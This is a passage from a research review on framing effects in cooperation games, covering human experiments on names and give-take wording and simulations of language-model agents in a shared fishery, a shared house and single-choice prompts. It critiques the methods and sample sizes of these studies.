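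*Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) reports that people contributed more in a repeated sequential game under the Wall Street name than under the community name. The difference disappeared once the analysis controlled for what players expected of each other and what they thought others expected of them. This result fits the expectations account, although in a repeated game players' expectations also reflect how others have already behaved.

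Columbus, Münich and Gerpott (2020), in *Playing a different game*, favour another explanation. In two studies with 1,615 people, they asked players how much their interests seemed to conflict with the other player's. These perceptions statistically accounted for the effect of the name, while beliefs about the other player's behaviour and social preferences did not. In an exploratory test, changing the perceived conflict independently of the name also changed cooperation.

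In the example above, a player who expects cooperation with probability 0.6 values cooperating at 1.8 and defecting at 1.6. If a stock-market name makes him act as though a lone defector earned 5 instead of 4, the value of defecting rises to 2.2 and he defects, even though his expectations and his dislike of exploiting others have not changed. But this explanation fits poorly with the sequential experiment, because a second player can misjudge the conflict of interests just as easily as a player who chooses at the same time as his partner.

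Columbus and colleagues reproduced the effect when players could only cooperate or defect, but not when they could choose how much to cooperate, as they can in most public goods games.

### Names that work differently for different people

The effect of a name depends on what it means to the people who read it. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects* (Eriksson and Strimling, 2014) describes a study by Dufwenberg and colleagues that compared a "community experiment" with an unnamed one in Switzerland and Germany. The Swiss contributed more under the community name, while the Germans contributed less. Dufwenberg and colleagues suggested that the German word *Gemeinschaft* has positive connotations in Switzerland and negative ones in Germany.

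Men and women may also respond differently to framing. In *Gender differences in social framing effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2013), women's choices in a prisoner's dilemma depended strongly on the game's name, while men's did not. But in some give-take experiments, men were more sensitive to the frame. A sample with more women could therefore show a larger label effect and a smaller give-take gap.

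Differences between names can appear over repeated rounds even when a single decision does not show them. Bernold and colleagues found that in a single decision, people gave between 52% and 59% of their tokens under all four names, with no significant differences. The same people then played ten rounds, with new groups each time, and gave 56% in the Community Game and 37% in the Wall Street Game.

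Most of that difference came from people with high concern for others, whose contributions fell from 76% to 67% in the Community Game and from 49% to 29% in the Wall Street Game. But each name was used in only two sessions, and because the groups kept changing, everyone in a session could influence everyone else. A chance difference between sessions could have grown over the ten rounds just as an effect of the name would.

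### What people supply when the wording is neutral

Experimenters often use neutral wording, hoping players will respond only to the payoffs. Engel and Rand (2014), in *What does "clean" really mean?*, asked what story people supply when they get none. They gave 809 Americans online a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in one of four versions. The first used neutral language. The second described the two players as a team, the third as people who could jointly protect themselves against possible losses, and the fourth as competitors setting prices in a market.

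The experiment also used two sets of payoffs. Cooperating gave the other player 20 cents and cost the cooperator 8 cents in one set and 16 cents in the other. The cooperation rates below are calculated from the coefficients of Engel and Rand's regression.

| Wording | Cooperation when it costs 8 cents | Cooperation when it costs 16 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 74% | 54% |
| Contributing to a team | 73% | 48% |
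| Joint protection against losses | 77% | 39% |
| Competition in a market | 57% | 39% |

The team story did not significantly change cooperation, but the competition story lowered it by 17 points in one case and 15 in the other. Engel and Rand conclude that people already treat a neutral game as a cooperative one. About 39% of participants failed at least one question about the payoffs, but the competition story still had an effect when they were excluded.

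The competition story may also change what people consider right. Two sellers who cooperate on prices are colluding against their customers, so a player who defects in that story may not feel he has behaved badly. The protection story lowered cooperation only when players had to give up a lot to cooperate.

To look for these self-supplied stories, Eriksson and Strimling described an unnamed public goods game to 193 people and asked what it reminded them of. The 61% who thought of teamwork said they would give 56 of 100 units, and the others said 45. In another group of 90 people, those who read the name "Teamwork Game" said they would give 57, and those who read "Paying Taxes Game" said 41. People with the same expectations of others gave about the same amount whether or not they thought of teamwork, as the expectations account predicts. When Eriksson and Strimling paid a random tenth of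 participants according to their decisions, the difference between the two names shrank from 16 points to about 9 and was not quite statistically significant.

People's first reaction to competitive wording is not always selfish. In *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas* (Cone and Rand, 2014), 751 people made one decision in a four-player public goods game, either within ten seconds or after waiting at least that long. The instructions described the other players as either "opponents" or fellow members of a group. Time pressure raised contributions when the others were called opponents but made no significant difference when they were called group members. In the give-take experiments by Isler and colleagues, time pressure lowered cooperation in the take-some frame. Time pressure can therefore have opposite effects under a competitive story and a take-some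 frame, although both framings may reduce cooperation on average.

### Moral words and punishment

Experimenters can also label the choices themselves. In *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game*, Mieth, Buchner and Bell (2021) gave some participants the options "I cooperate" and "I cheat" and others the options "A" and "B". After each round, participants could pay to reduce their partner's earnings. In the first experiment, 98 participants each played with 20 computer-controlled partners, who could not punish them.

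The moral words made people more likely to punish a partner who had cheated, even when they had also cheated, but did not raise cooperation. In a second experiment, where the partners punished cheating too, the moral words did raise cooperation. Mieth and colleagues suggest that being punished for cheating may make the norm matter more to people. Since they compared two separate experiments, other differences between the samples could also have contributed.

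They also review earlier work in which moral words usually raised cooperation. In one early exception, people cooperated less when the options were labeled "cooperation" and "competition" than when they were labeled with letters. The experimenters thought the words had made the payoffs easier to understand, which would help selfish players see which option was best for them.

### The label experiments taken together

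Bernold and colleagues list eleven label experiments and give a numerical difference for eight. The table shows the seven of those eight that compare a cooperative name with a neutral or less cooperative one. These include a Norwegian experiment by Rege and Telle, in which players put money into a "community box" or a "box", and one by De Haan and Van Veldhuizen, in which the name referred to bankers instead of a community.

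| Experiment | Wordings compared | People | Difference in cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberman and colleagues | Community, Wall Street | 48 | +34.6 points |
| Rege and Telle | Community, neutral | 40 | +20.7 |
| Ellingsen and co-authors, 2012 | Community, Stock Market | 448 | +18.5 |
| Columbus and colleagues | Community, Stock Exchange | 204 | +10.7 |
| Eriksson and Strimling | Teamwork, Paying Taxes | 528 | +8.7 |
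| Brandts and Schwieren | Community, Stock Exchange | 93 | −0.5 |
| De Haan and Van Veldhuizen | Community, Banker | 52 | −8.9 |

The average difference is 12 points, whether or not experiments are weighted by their number of people. The standard deviation between experiments is 14 points. But the largest and smallest differences both come from prisoner's dilemmas with about 50 people, where chance alone could move the result by that much. In the three largest samples, the difference is between 9 and 19 points.

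The list understates how much a competitive story can affect cooperation. It counts Engel and Rand's experiment as a null result because it includes only their comparison of the team story with neutral wording. However, it also omits the null result that Columbus and colleagues found when players could choose how much to cooperate, and including that result would lower the average.

### Pooled evidence on giving and taking

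*Taking games* is a meta-analysis that pools experiments on the dictator game, in which one person alone divides the money. People leave recipients about 35.5% of the money when the recipient starts with it and they can take from it, but give about 27.5% when they start with it themselves, a gap of 8 points. The gap is larger when the recipient is a charity, as in the experiment by Keser and colleagues, and when the person deciding has earned the money first.

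That figure does not apply to social dilemmas, where the gap is more often positive. Grežo and Pilárik (2023), in *The Role of Framing Effect and Social Value Orientation in Cooperation*, cite 16 studies in which negative framing or uncooperative labels reduced cooperation and 16 with little, mixed or no effect. Their list mixes labels with other frames and groups Brewer and Kramer with Andreoni, despite their opposite results. Averaging the effects of "negative" frames would therefore combine give-take gaps of opposite sign.

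Grežo and Pilárik found no framing effect in repeated games with 79 students, and no sign that people who care more about others responded differently to the framing. They also cite a 2009 meta-analysis of 82 studies by Balliet and co-authors, in which concern for others predicted cooperation better in negatively framed dilemmas. This supports De Dreu and McCusker's proposal that a loss frame strengthens a person's existing inclination.

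The Cooperation Databank is the best resource for a pooled estimate. It covers 2,636 studies from 1958 to 2017, with 356,283 participants in 78 societies (Spadaro, Tiddi and colleagues, *The Cooperation Databank*, 2022). Trained coders recorded each study's design and results. Users can run meta-analyses, test whether study features explain differences in the results, check for publication bias and calculate the sample size a new experiment needs.

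To estimate the give-take gap, a user of the databank would need studies that compared the two frames with identical payoffs. Comparing average cooperation between all public goods games and all resource dilemmas would be misleading, because the databank defines a resource dilemma as a game in which the pool regrows. The databank also ends before several of the largest framing experiments.

*Institutions and cooperation* pooled 2,340 average levels of cooperation from about 230,000 people to examine how the structure of a game affects cooperation. People cooperated more when their interests conflicted less, and sanctions and communication raised cooperation most. Evidence for an effect of group size or of changing partners was inconsistent.

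### A human baseline

The largest experiments on single decisions in linear public goods games with identical payoffs, by Gächter and colleagues and by Isler and colleagues, found positive give-take gaps of about 5 to 13 points. The average weighted by sample size is 7 points, and the largest sample had the smallest gap. These experiments come from overlapping groups of researchers, and others have found no gap or a negative one, as Cox and Stoddard did in their first round.

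| Change in the description | Typical difference in cooperation | Spread between experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Giving instead of leaving, one decision, linear game | +5 to +13 points | many null results, some negative |
| Giving instead of taking, dictator game | −8 points | as low as −41 with a charity |
| Cooperative name instead of a neutral or less cooperative one | about +12 points | −9 to +35 |
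| Competition story instead of neutral wording | −15 to −17 points | one experiment with two sets of payoffs |

Published gaps are probably too large on average, because small experiments can detect only large ones. In the single decision that Bernold and colleagues studied, individual contributions had a standard deviation of about 30% of the endowment. With 60 people per frame, a gap must reach about 11 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. If the true gap is 5 points, every significant positive result at this sample size is more than twice the true size. An 80% chance of detecting a gap requires about 290 people per frame if the true gap is 7 points, and about 560 if it is 5 points.

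## Simulated groups of language agents that harvest a resource or clear a nuisance

The human baseline comes from pairs of games with identical payoffs. Researchers who study groups of language agents have mostly used a simulated fishery, where agents can only take. The closest equivalent to giving is a simulated house where agents clear away trash. Groups lasted far longer in the house than in the fishery, but the simulations differ in much more than whether agents give or take, and the agents' poor arithmetic may explain a good part of the result.

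### The fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a program that simulates groups managing a shared resource. Five agents, all running the same language model, fish a lake for up to twelve months. The lake starts with 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent privately names a catch between 0 and 100 tons, and the program carries out all five choices at once. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, the program hands out all the fish at random, one ton at a time. A "mayor" then announces what each agent caught, and the agents discuss it in a group chat. At the end of the month the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses and nobody can fish again.

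The prompt describes each agent as a fisherman who earns $1,000 per ton and wants to optimise his income over many months. It does not mention that the simulation stops after twelve.

When the lake is full and each of the five agents catches 10 tons, 50 tons remain and double to 100. If one agent catches 11, the remaining 49 tons become 98, and the group can catch only 48 tons the next month, instead of 50, if the lake is to refill. If the agents share that two-ton loss equally, the one who overfished loses 0.4 tons and keeps a net gain of 0.6, the same figures as for a token in the 80-token game. The two games differ when the stock gets low, because nobody can catch anything once the lake has collapsed.

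Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models of the time, and most never sustained a resource for the full twelve months. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 53% of runs across a fishery and two retellings with the same stock dynamics, one about shepherds on a shared pasture and one about factory owners whose production pollutes a river. The retellings are what this report calls label frames, and the models did worse with them than with the fishery. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because it involves one quantity, while the other stories involve two, such as grass and sheep.

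Piatti and colleagues' other tests also point to difficulties with reasoning. When models chose a catch alone, without discussion, even the best chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. A model's score on this test correlated strongly with how long its groups survived. The researchers then added a sentence to the agents' memory saying that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, and average survival rose by four months. They called this "universalization", after the moral question of what would happen if everybody did the same. But Silverio et al. repeated the experiment in *Reproducibility Study* and concluded that the improvement came mainly from the number in the sentence. Abstract ethical prompts helped less than prompts that contained a number.

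### The shared house

In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery simulation and added an "inverse environment", in which five housemates decide each month how much of their accumulating trash to take out. If the trash reaches 100 units, the house becomes unlivable and the run ends. A landlord replaces the mayor, and the housemates talk after each round, as the fishermen do.

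Eleven models played both versions. The table gives the average number of months that their groups survived, out of twelve.

| Model | Fishery | Trash |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 12 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B | 2 | 12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.3 | 0 |

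Three of the eleven models survived every run of the fishery, and eight survived every run of the trash scenario. Seven models lasted longer with trash, and only the smallest, Qwen2.5-0.5B, did worse. Average survival across all eleven was about 4 months in the fishery and more than 10 in the trash scenario.

DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o settled on a steady catch in the fishery, but with trash they would suddenly remove much less in one month and make up for it in the next. Curvo and colleagues interpret these dips as attempts to avoid collecting trash. GPT-4o-mini was just as irregular.

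The agents also reached different kinds of agreement in conversation. When the fishermen agreed on anything, it was a maximum catch, usually 10 tons each, whereas the housemates agreed on a minimum amount of trash to take out. In the sixth month of one DeepSeek-V3 run, the five housemates had taken out 7, 11, 10, 14 and 8 units, all below the minimum of 15 they had set. They lowered the minimum to 12 and proposed that one housemate a month, in rotation, take out 5 more. The housemates repeatedly discussed rotas like this, but the fishermen never did.

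### Why the two games are not equivalent

Curvo and colleagues describe the scenarios as mathematically equivalent, differing only in whether the agents want the resource. That may be true of how the stock changes. Suppose trash doubles each month, as the fish do, and 60 units are present before anyone acts.

| Total removed | Left | After doubling | If the units are fish | If the units are trash |
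|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 100 | the lake is full | the house is unlivable |
| 30 | 30 | 60 | no change | no change |
| 50 | 10 | 20 | the lake is badly depleted | the house is much cleaner |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | the lake has collapsed | the house is clean |

The arithmetic is the same in both stories, but a large number destroys the lake in one and saves the house in the other. Unlike in the 80-token game, a choice in one version has no counterpart in the other that would leave every agent equally well off.

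This matters a lot in the first month, when the agents have to act before they can talk. If five agents pick whole numbers from 0 to 100 at random, they will take more than 95 tons over 99% of the time, which is enough to wipe out the lake's stock. In a house with 100 units of trash, the same random numbers would nearly always leave the house almost clean. A group could therefore fail the first test and pass the second without understanding or caring about either. An agent that answers 15 to every question about tokens poses a less extreme form of the same problem.

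GPT-4o-mini's reversal makes more sense if its agents divide whatever is there by five, which empties a lake but also leads each agent to do its full share of the housework. In the fishery, its agents caught an average of 20 tons each, with no inequality, and the lake was empty after one month. All five had evidently taken exactly 20 tons, an equal share of the whole lake. Curvo and colleagues also put a GPT-4o-mini agent into a group with four DeepSeek-V3 agents. When another agent asked why it had taken 20 tons, it replied that this seemed a good balance between its own catch and leaving enough fish for everybody. After the others explained that 10 tons was the limit, it took 10 the next month.

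The sentence about what happens if everyone overfishes tells agents where the limit lies without changing the story. With that sentence in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B also survived all twelve months in the fishery. For these three models, stating the limit as a number improved survival as much as replacing the lake with a house. Qwen2.5-7B improved but survived in only a third of its runs. Llama-2-13B still emptied the lake in the first month, so not knowing the limit cannot fully explain its failure.

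The two scenarios also differ in what an agent gives up by cooperating. A fisherman who holds back gives up $1,000 per ton. Curvo and colleagues say that the housemates spend time and resources removing trash, but they don't say how much, and they don't print the prompt that the housemates received. None of their measures records what an agent gave up by cleaning. They replaced the fishermen's total gain with a "total loss", which reflects the aim of keeping the trash down. If agents see themselves as giving up little or nothing by cleaning, the house is barely a social dilemma, because a selfish housemate would also want the trash gone. The sudden dips in removal suggest that the agents treated cleaning as a burden, but we can't tell how large that burden was compared with losing a ton of fish.

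### Loss aversion or housework

Curvo and colleagues connect their result with loss aversion, which they describe as taking greater risks to avoid losses than to achieve gains. That description fits the data badly, because removing plenty of trash is the cautious choice in the house, and the groups that risked their future were the ones that overfished in pursuit of gains. In their conclusion they also call the effect "risk aversion", which instead means preferring a certain outcome to an uncertain one with the same average.

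Even in its usual sense, loss aversion could explain either result, because a housemate may lose time by cleaning or a livable home by not cleaning. A proper test would state a price for each unit of trash removed and describe that price as a loss in one version and as a smaller gain in the other, keeping the trash and the house the same in both.

The familiarity of the story may matter more. Text about shared houses is full of chore charts and complaints about housemates who don't do their chores, and it nearly always treats doing one's share as the right answer. Curvo and colleagues similarly suggest that the rotas come from the way people commonly share out unpleasant chores. A model that continues text as people would, or that follows the norms associated with a prompt, would then do well in the shared-house scenario even without a general preference for giving over taking.

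The fishery and the house also differ in both what cooperation requires and what the group shares. The next table sorts the GovSim stories by these two features.

| | The group shares something good | The group suffers from something bad |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating means holding back | fishery, pasture | pollution |
| Cooperating means doing something | no scenario | trash |

Comparing the pollution and trash stories would come closer to isolating the effect of the agents' action, because both stories involve a nuisance. Curvo and colleagues ran only the fishery alongside trash, to save computing time. Piatti and colleagues found that models did worse with pollution than with fish, so a nuisance alone does not seem to help. A story about restocking a lake would add the missing combination, in which agents replenish a resource.

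### What the comparison can support

Curvo and colleagues used three runs per model for the fishery. They say they used five for their new experiments, but they give three in an appendix note. Their reported survival rate of 0.3 for Llama-2-7B with trash is consistent with one run in three and impossible with five runs. A model with a true survival rate of 40% would survive all three runs about 6% of the time. The runs may also be nearly identical, because Piatti and colleagues had set the temperature to zero and Curvo and colleagues say they kept the original configuration.

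Most of the evidence therefore comes from the agreement between models. Seven improvements against one decline would be fairly unusual by chance, and the improvements are very large. But four of the eleven models are related, as members of the Llama family, and all eleven would benefit in the same way if high numbers were safe in the house.

The models are also old. The newest, DeepSeek-V3, came out in December 2024. But newer models do not always manage the fishery well either. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) ran a version of GovSim on eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each agent needed seven tons of fish a month to stay in the game, which a well-managed lake could easily provide. When agents had no power to make binding rules, at least one agent survived all twelve months in 72.5% of 40 runs, and no agent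 starved in 52.5%. A matched comparison on these models could therefore still show a difference in either direction.

Curvo and colleagues' result points the same way as the human baseline if taking out trash counts as giving. Groups did better when cooperating meant acting than when it meant holding back, and the largest human experiments also found more cooperation by giving, by an average of 7 percentage points. This agreement is weak evidence that language agents share the human tendency. Months of survival can't be converted into a share of tokens, and a small difference in restraint can decide whether a lake lasts or collapses at once. Survival can't show a gap for the models that survived both versions, and two of them, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, were individually less steady with trash. Sonnemans and colleagues' experiment also points the other way, since people ended up cooperating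 less when the aim was to prevent something bad.

### Changing who the agents are

A description can also change the people around the resource while keeping the resource the same. In *Framing the commons* (Ghadjari, Saidi and colleagues, 2026), six agents discussed how six farming firms should share a river that runs low in the dry season. The group had to choose a policy for the next 15 years that either left each firm largely free to use and trade water or imposed collective limits in dry periods. After four rounds of discussion, the agents stated their final positions.

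| What the agents were, and what they heard | Runs | Policy the group supported |
|---|---|---|
| Company experts, little extra guidance | 3 | flexible use |
| Company experts, with warnings about drought, crop losses and costs | 2 | flexible use |
| Company experts, with the tragedy of the commons mentioned | 1 | flexible use |
| Landowners concerned with the long-term care of the land | 1 | restricted use |
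| Landowners concerned with short-term returns and a way out | 1 | flexible use |

The agents considered the warnings but treated drought as something to manage through trading, storage and different crops. When the moderator raised the tragedy of the commons, several replied that a market price for water would discourage overuse. Ghadjari and colleagues conclude that an agent's role affected the decision more than added information did.

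That conclusion rests mainly on two runs, one for each kind of landowner. If one of the eight groups picked restricted use by chance, there is a one-in-eight chance that it would be the long-term landowners. The six agents' votes are also not independent, because the agents all used models from one family and had heard each other speak four times. The roles also give the agents goals, in addition to redescribing the situation. An agent playing a landowner devoted to the long-term health of the land can faithfully pursue that goal by choosing the protective policy. The experiment has no payoffs, so there is no way to tell which policy would have served a firm's interests. It provides little evidence about giving and taking, though it suggests that warning such agents about a commons problem may not make them more protective.

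A larger experiment found that such starting attitudes mattered much less. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a fishery in which the agents receive no payoff formula and have to learn the consequences of fishing from experience. They can give up some of their own payoff to punish each other, and each round they propose and vote on a norm for the group. Some agents began with an altruistic belief, such as preserving the lake for future generations, and others with a selfish one, such as catching as much as possible while fish were plentiful. Gupta and colleagues compared altruistic, selfish and mixed groups for seven models, with ten runs of up to 50 rounds for each combination.

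When the fish regrew quickly, the choice of model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival time and the mix of starting beliefs for 2%. When they regrew slowly, the choice of model accounted for 6%, the mix of beliefs for 2%, and the interaction between the two for another 11%. Altruistic beliefs tended to help groups of larger models, while groups of smaller models collapsed early regardless of their starting beliefs. Each agent consumed a fixed amount of fish per round and died if it ran out, and some altruistic groups of smaller models starved because they fished too little.

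The results may differ from those in the river basin for several reasons. In Gupta and colleagues' fishery, the agents saw the results of their choices and could revise their norms, so the effect of an opening sentence could fade over many rounds. The landowners in the river basin kept their role throughout and never learned how their policy turned out. Both experiments show that the wording around a commons can matter, but neither includes a version in which agents give.

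### Why a public goods game beside a common pool does not isolate the frame

Several recent studies include both a game of giving and a game of taking. The largest is *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Each model wrote a strategy in plain language and then turned it into a short computer program, which played the game instead of the model deciding each round. This let the researchers test groups of up to 256 players. They asked for two kinds of strategy, "collective" and "selfish", with four synonyms for each, and collected 512 programs for each combination of model, kind of strategy and game.

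The table shows how often the programs cooperated when each was run against every possible history of the other players' cooperation in a four-player game of seven rounds.

| Model and instruction | Public goods game | Common pool | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, collective | 68% | 51% | +17 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, collective | 39% | 33% | +6 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, collective | 67% | 67% | 0 |
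| Claude Haiku 4.5, selfish | 8% | 28% | −20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, selfish | 14% | 12% | +2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, selfish | 9% | 15% | −6 |

The figures in the last column should not be read as give-take gaps, because the games also have different payoffs. Read that way, they would nearly cancel out on average, and Claude's two figures would suggest that the sign depends on whether the agent has been told to be generous. In the public goods game with four players, a player who defects gains half a unit, each of the others loses half a unit, and the next round starts afresh. In the common pool, a player who defects at full stock doubles his harvest from 2 units to 4. If the other three hold back, the stock recovers only to 84% of its capacity, so everyone's next harvest shrinks. If all four defect in the first round, the pool is empty for good. As in other pools that regrow, even a selfish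 player therefore has a reason for restraint. Claude's selfish programs did behave this way, fishing hard at first and cooperating more in later rounds, when the stock would probably be low.

The prompts also differ from those in the human experiments in a way that could hide a framing effect. Both games label the actions C, for "Cooperate", and D, for "Defect", whether cooperating means contributing to a project or holding back from a harvest. An agent asked for an altruistic strategy can therefore choose C from the label, with little need to consider whether the game involves giving or taking.

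In the common pool game, programs written for a "collective" strategy behaved more like the selfish programs than like those written for an "altruistic", "benevolent" or "prosocial" one. This happened with all three models, but not in the other two games. The same word can therefore lead to different behaviour in different games, perhaps because a collective strategy for a shared resource suggests using it efficiently.

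The lake game and public goods game in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) have different rules, which could produce a large gap in cooperation unrelated to framing. In the lake game, each fisherman catches between 0 and 5 fish, and everyone gets nothing if the total exceeds three per fisherman. In the public goods game, each player has 5 tokens, and the program multiplies contributions by 1.5 and divides them equally. The prompts for both games tell the agent to maximise its own payout. If the others catch 3 fish each, the agent's best choice is also 3, because a fourth would put the total over the limit. In the public goods game, its best choice is to contribute nothing. A selfish agent that expects the others to fish up to the limit would therefore leave 40% of its possible catch in the lake and give 0% of its tokens, an apparent gap of −40 points.

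No published study appears to have given current language agents the same dilemma in both frames with identical payoffs. It would not be hard to do. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) includes a game in which ten players each take between 0 and 10 units from a pool of 100, and the program triples what is left and shares it equally. A player who takes *x* earns

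*x* + 0.3 × (100 − all units taken).

In the matching game, each player starts with 10 units and the pool is empty. A player who gives *c* earns

10 − *c* + 0.3 × (all units given).

The two formulas match in the same way as those for the 80-token game, with *x* = 10 − *c*.

The fishery could also have an equivalent giving version. At the start of each month, the program could divide the fish equally among the agents' tanks, 20 tons each when the lake is full, and each agent would choose how many tons to release. The released fish would double as before. The taking version would need to limit each agent's catch to one fifth of the stock, since the original rules let a single agent request everything. Releasing 10 tons from the tank would then have the same consequences for everyone as catching 10 tons from the lake, in every month.

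An agent that splits the lake into five equal parts would catch 20 tons in the taking version. In the releasing version the fish are already split, so dividing equally doesn't determine how much the agent should release. To test whether a gap between the versions came from the frame's effect on what the agent expects of others, researchers could disclose the rule that a scripted partner will follow, as the prompt does in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. The agent would then know in both frames what the other player was going to do.

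## Single-choice experiments on wording in language models

In the simulated fisheries and houses, the incentives usually changed along with the story. In simpler experiments, a model makes one decision or plays a short game against one partner, and the researchers try to change only the text. The experiments below vary the story around the game, the size of the numbers in it, or whether outcomes appear as gains or losses. None compares giving with taking. Several of the rewritten texts also change the incentives or leave out part of the rules.

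### Competitors and common enemies

Engel and Rand found that people cooperated less in a prisoner's dilemma when the instructions described a competition. Researchers later adapted the design for 200 pairs of language agents. In each of ten rounds, one agent chose first and the other responded after seeing that choice. Both knew the number of rounds in advance. In the neutral version of the instructions, each agent was "together with another participant". In the second version the two had "a joint enemy", and in the third they were competing against each other. Both agents in a pair ran the same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and the prompt contained no instruction to maximise their earnings.

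Two purely selfish players who know when the game ends should defect throughout. The agents cooperated far more often, and the lower end of the confidence interval never fell below 30% in any round or version. Both models cooperated most under the neutral wording, less under the joint-enemy wording, and least under the competitive wording. The differences were larger in GPT-4. The researchers had expected the two models to respond alike, and speculated that OpenAI's later training may have made GPT-4's answers more "normative".

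The order of the three versions resembles the order in the human results. The size of the differences is harder to interpret, because a small effect on each decision can grow over ten rounds, as it can in repeated games between people.

The pattern changed when GPT-4 played with people. In August 2023, 304 students in Cologne played for money as second movers, with GPT-4 always moving first. Cooperation was lower than between two agents, the wording mattered less, and the joint-enemy version produced the most cooperation, mainly because of GPT-4's choices. In the first round, 41% of the students defected under the neutral wording, 32% in the joint-enemy version and 44% in the competition version. GPT-4 began cooperatively but retaliated against defection. Under the neutral wording, students who cooperated in the first round earned an average of 169 points over the game, compared with 102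 for those who defected.

The researchers suggest that pairing a human with a machine itself acts as a powerful frame. A simpler possibility is that an agent that reacts strongly to what its partner has just done relies less on hints in the instructions, and many of these students gave it something to react to.

In an earlier study, *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, Lorè and Heydari (2023) tested whether the structure of a game or the story around it had more influence on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2. GPT-3.5 mostly followed the story, while the other two adjusted to both the story and the payoffs. This is compatible with GPT-4's stronger response to wording, since a model can respond to payoffs when they vary and still respond strongly to a story when they don't. Companies have long since replaced all three models, so these experiments are now useful mainly for the questions they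 raised.

### A vote with two safe outcomes

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports the largest difference between two wordings. Wang and Zhang asked 82 models from 11 families to choose A or B in an imaginary vote by all of humanity, and gave every model each of two prompts 20 times. In Scenario A, anyone who chooses A "will survive", and anyone who chooses B will die if "less than 50%" choose B. In Scenario B, if more than half choose A, "those who chose Option B will die", and if more than half choose B, "everyone will survive". The models chose B in 4.3% of trials in Scenario A and 68.8% in Scenario B.

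Wang and Zhang call the prompts logically equivalent, but the table below shows that the two differ in what they spell out.

| What happens in the vote | Fate of someone who chose A | Fate of someone who chose B |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half choose B | Scenario A: stated (survives). Scenario B: left to inference | stated in both (dies) |
| Exactly half choose B | Scenario A: stated (survives). Scenario B: no rule | Scenario A: left to inference. Scenario B: no rule |
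| More than half choose B | stated in both (survives) | Scenario A: left to inference. Scenario B: stated (survives) |

The missing rule for an exact tie hardly matters, because a tie among billions of voters is so unlikely. The other omissions probably matter more. Scenario A gives option A an unconditional guarantee but omits that B can be safe. Scenario B links option B to a promise that everyone will survive but omits that A is always safe. A careful reader can work out the missing parts, but these models had to answer with a single letter. To test the framing alone, an experimenter would state every outcome in both prompts and change only the order or emphasis.

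The vote is not a social dilemma either. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, everyone gets 1 whether all choose B ("cooperate") or all choose A. This fails Dawes's second condition, that all do better when all cooperate than when all defect. His first condition fails too, because when a majority chooses B, a person who chooses B does just as well as one who chooses A.

The voters face a coordination problem with two outcomes in which nobody dies. Choosing A is safe whatever the others do. The only reason to choose B is that one more vote could help to save other people who might choose it. A model's choice of B may reflect concern for those people, or it may only reflect the option's position next to the words "everyone will survive". Wang and Zhang describe B as the cooperative choice, but 68.8% is not a cooperation rate in the sense used for public goods games or fisheries.

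As evidence that text can move an answer, though, the result is strong.

| Family | Models | Chose B in Scenario A | Chose B in Scenario B | Gave no clear choice, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3 | 0% | 100% | 2% / 0% |
| Llama | 7 | 0% | 85% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude | 14 | 0% | 71% | 25% / 29% |
| GPT | 18 | 9% | 71% | 2% / 9% |
| Qwen | 15 | 5% | 71% | 0% / 0% |
| Gemini | 4 | 0% | 38% | 14% / 13% |
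| DeepSeek | 3 | 25% | 35% | 0% / 0% |

The percentages count refusals and unclear replies as not choosing B. Without those replies, the overall figures become 4.5% and 76.5%, so the difference grows from 64.5 to 72 percentage points. When Claude models made a choice, they always chose A under the first prompt and B under the second.

The 3,280 responses carry much less information than 3,280 independent observations would. Wang and Zhang used a temperature of 0.1, at which a model mostly repeats its most likely answer, so the effective sample size is closer to 82, the number of models, and many of those models come from the same family. Even so, ten of the eleven families moved toward B by more than 37 points. The exception was DeepSeek, whose 10-point difference could be due to chance.

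Replies with visible reasoning were much less sensitive to the prompt. Under Scenario B, models chose B in 81.1% of replies without visible reasoning and 25.4% of those with it, as one would expect if reasoning makes it clearer that A is always safe. But Wang and Zhang did not randomly assign models to reason, so other differences between the models may explain part of the gap. They also propose that isolation makes models more sensitive to framing. Their experiment can't test this because none of its agents communicated.

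### Stories that only imply the payoffs

Robinson and Burden (2025), in *Framing the Game*, asked language models to make decisions in realistic stories. They used Llama 3.3 to generate about 6,000 short scenarios based on a prisoner's dilemma in which each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. The stories varied in topic, in whether the world was real or imaginary, and in whether the two parties were allies, enemies or neither. They then told GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 to decide as one of the characters and to ignore any future consequences.

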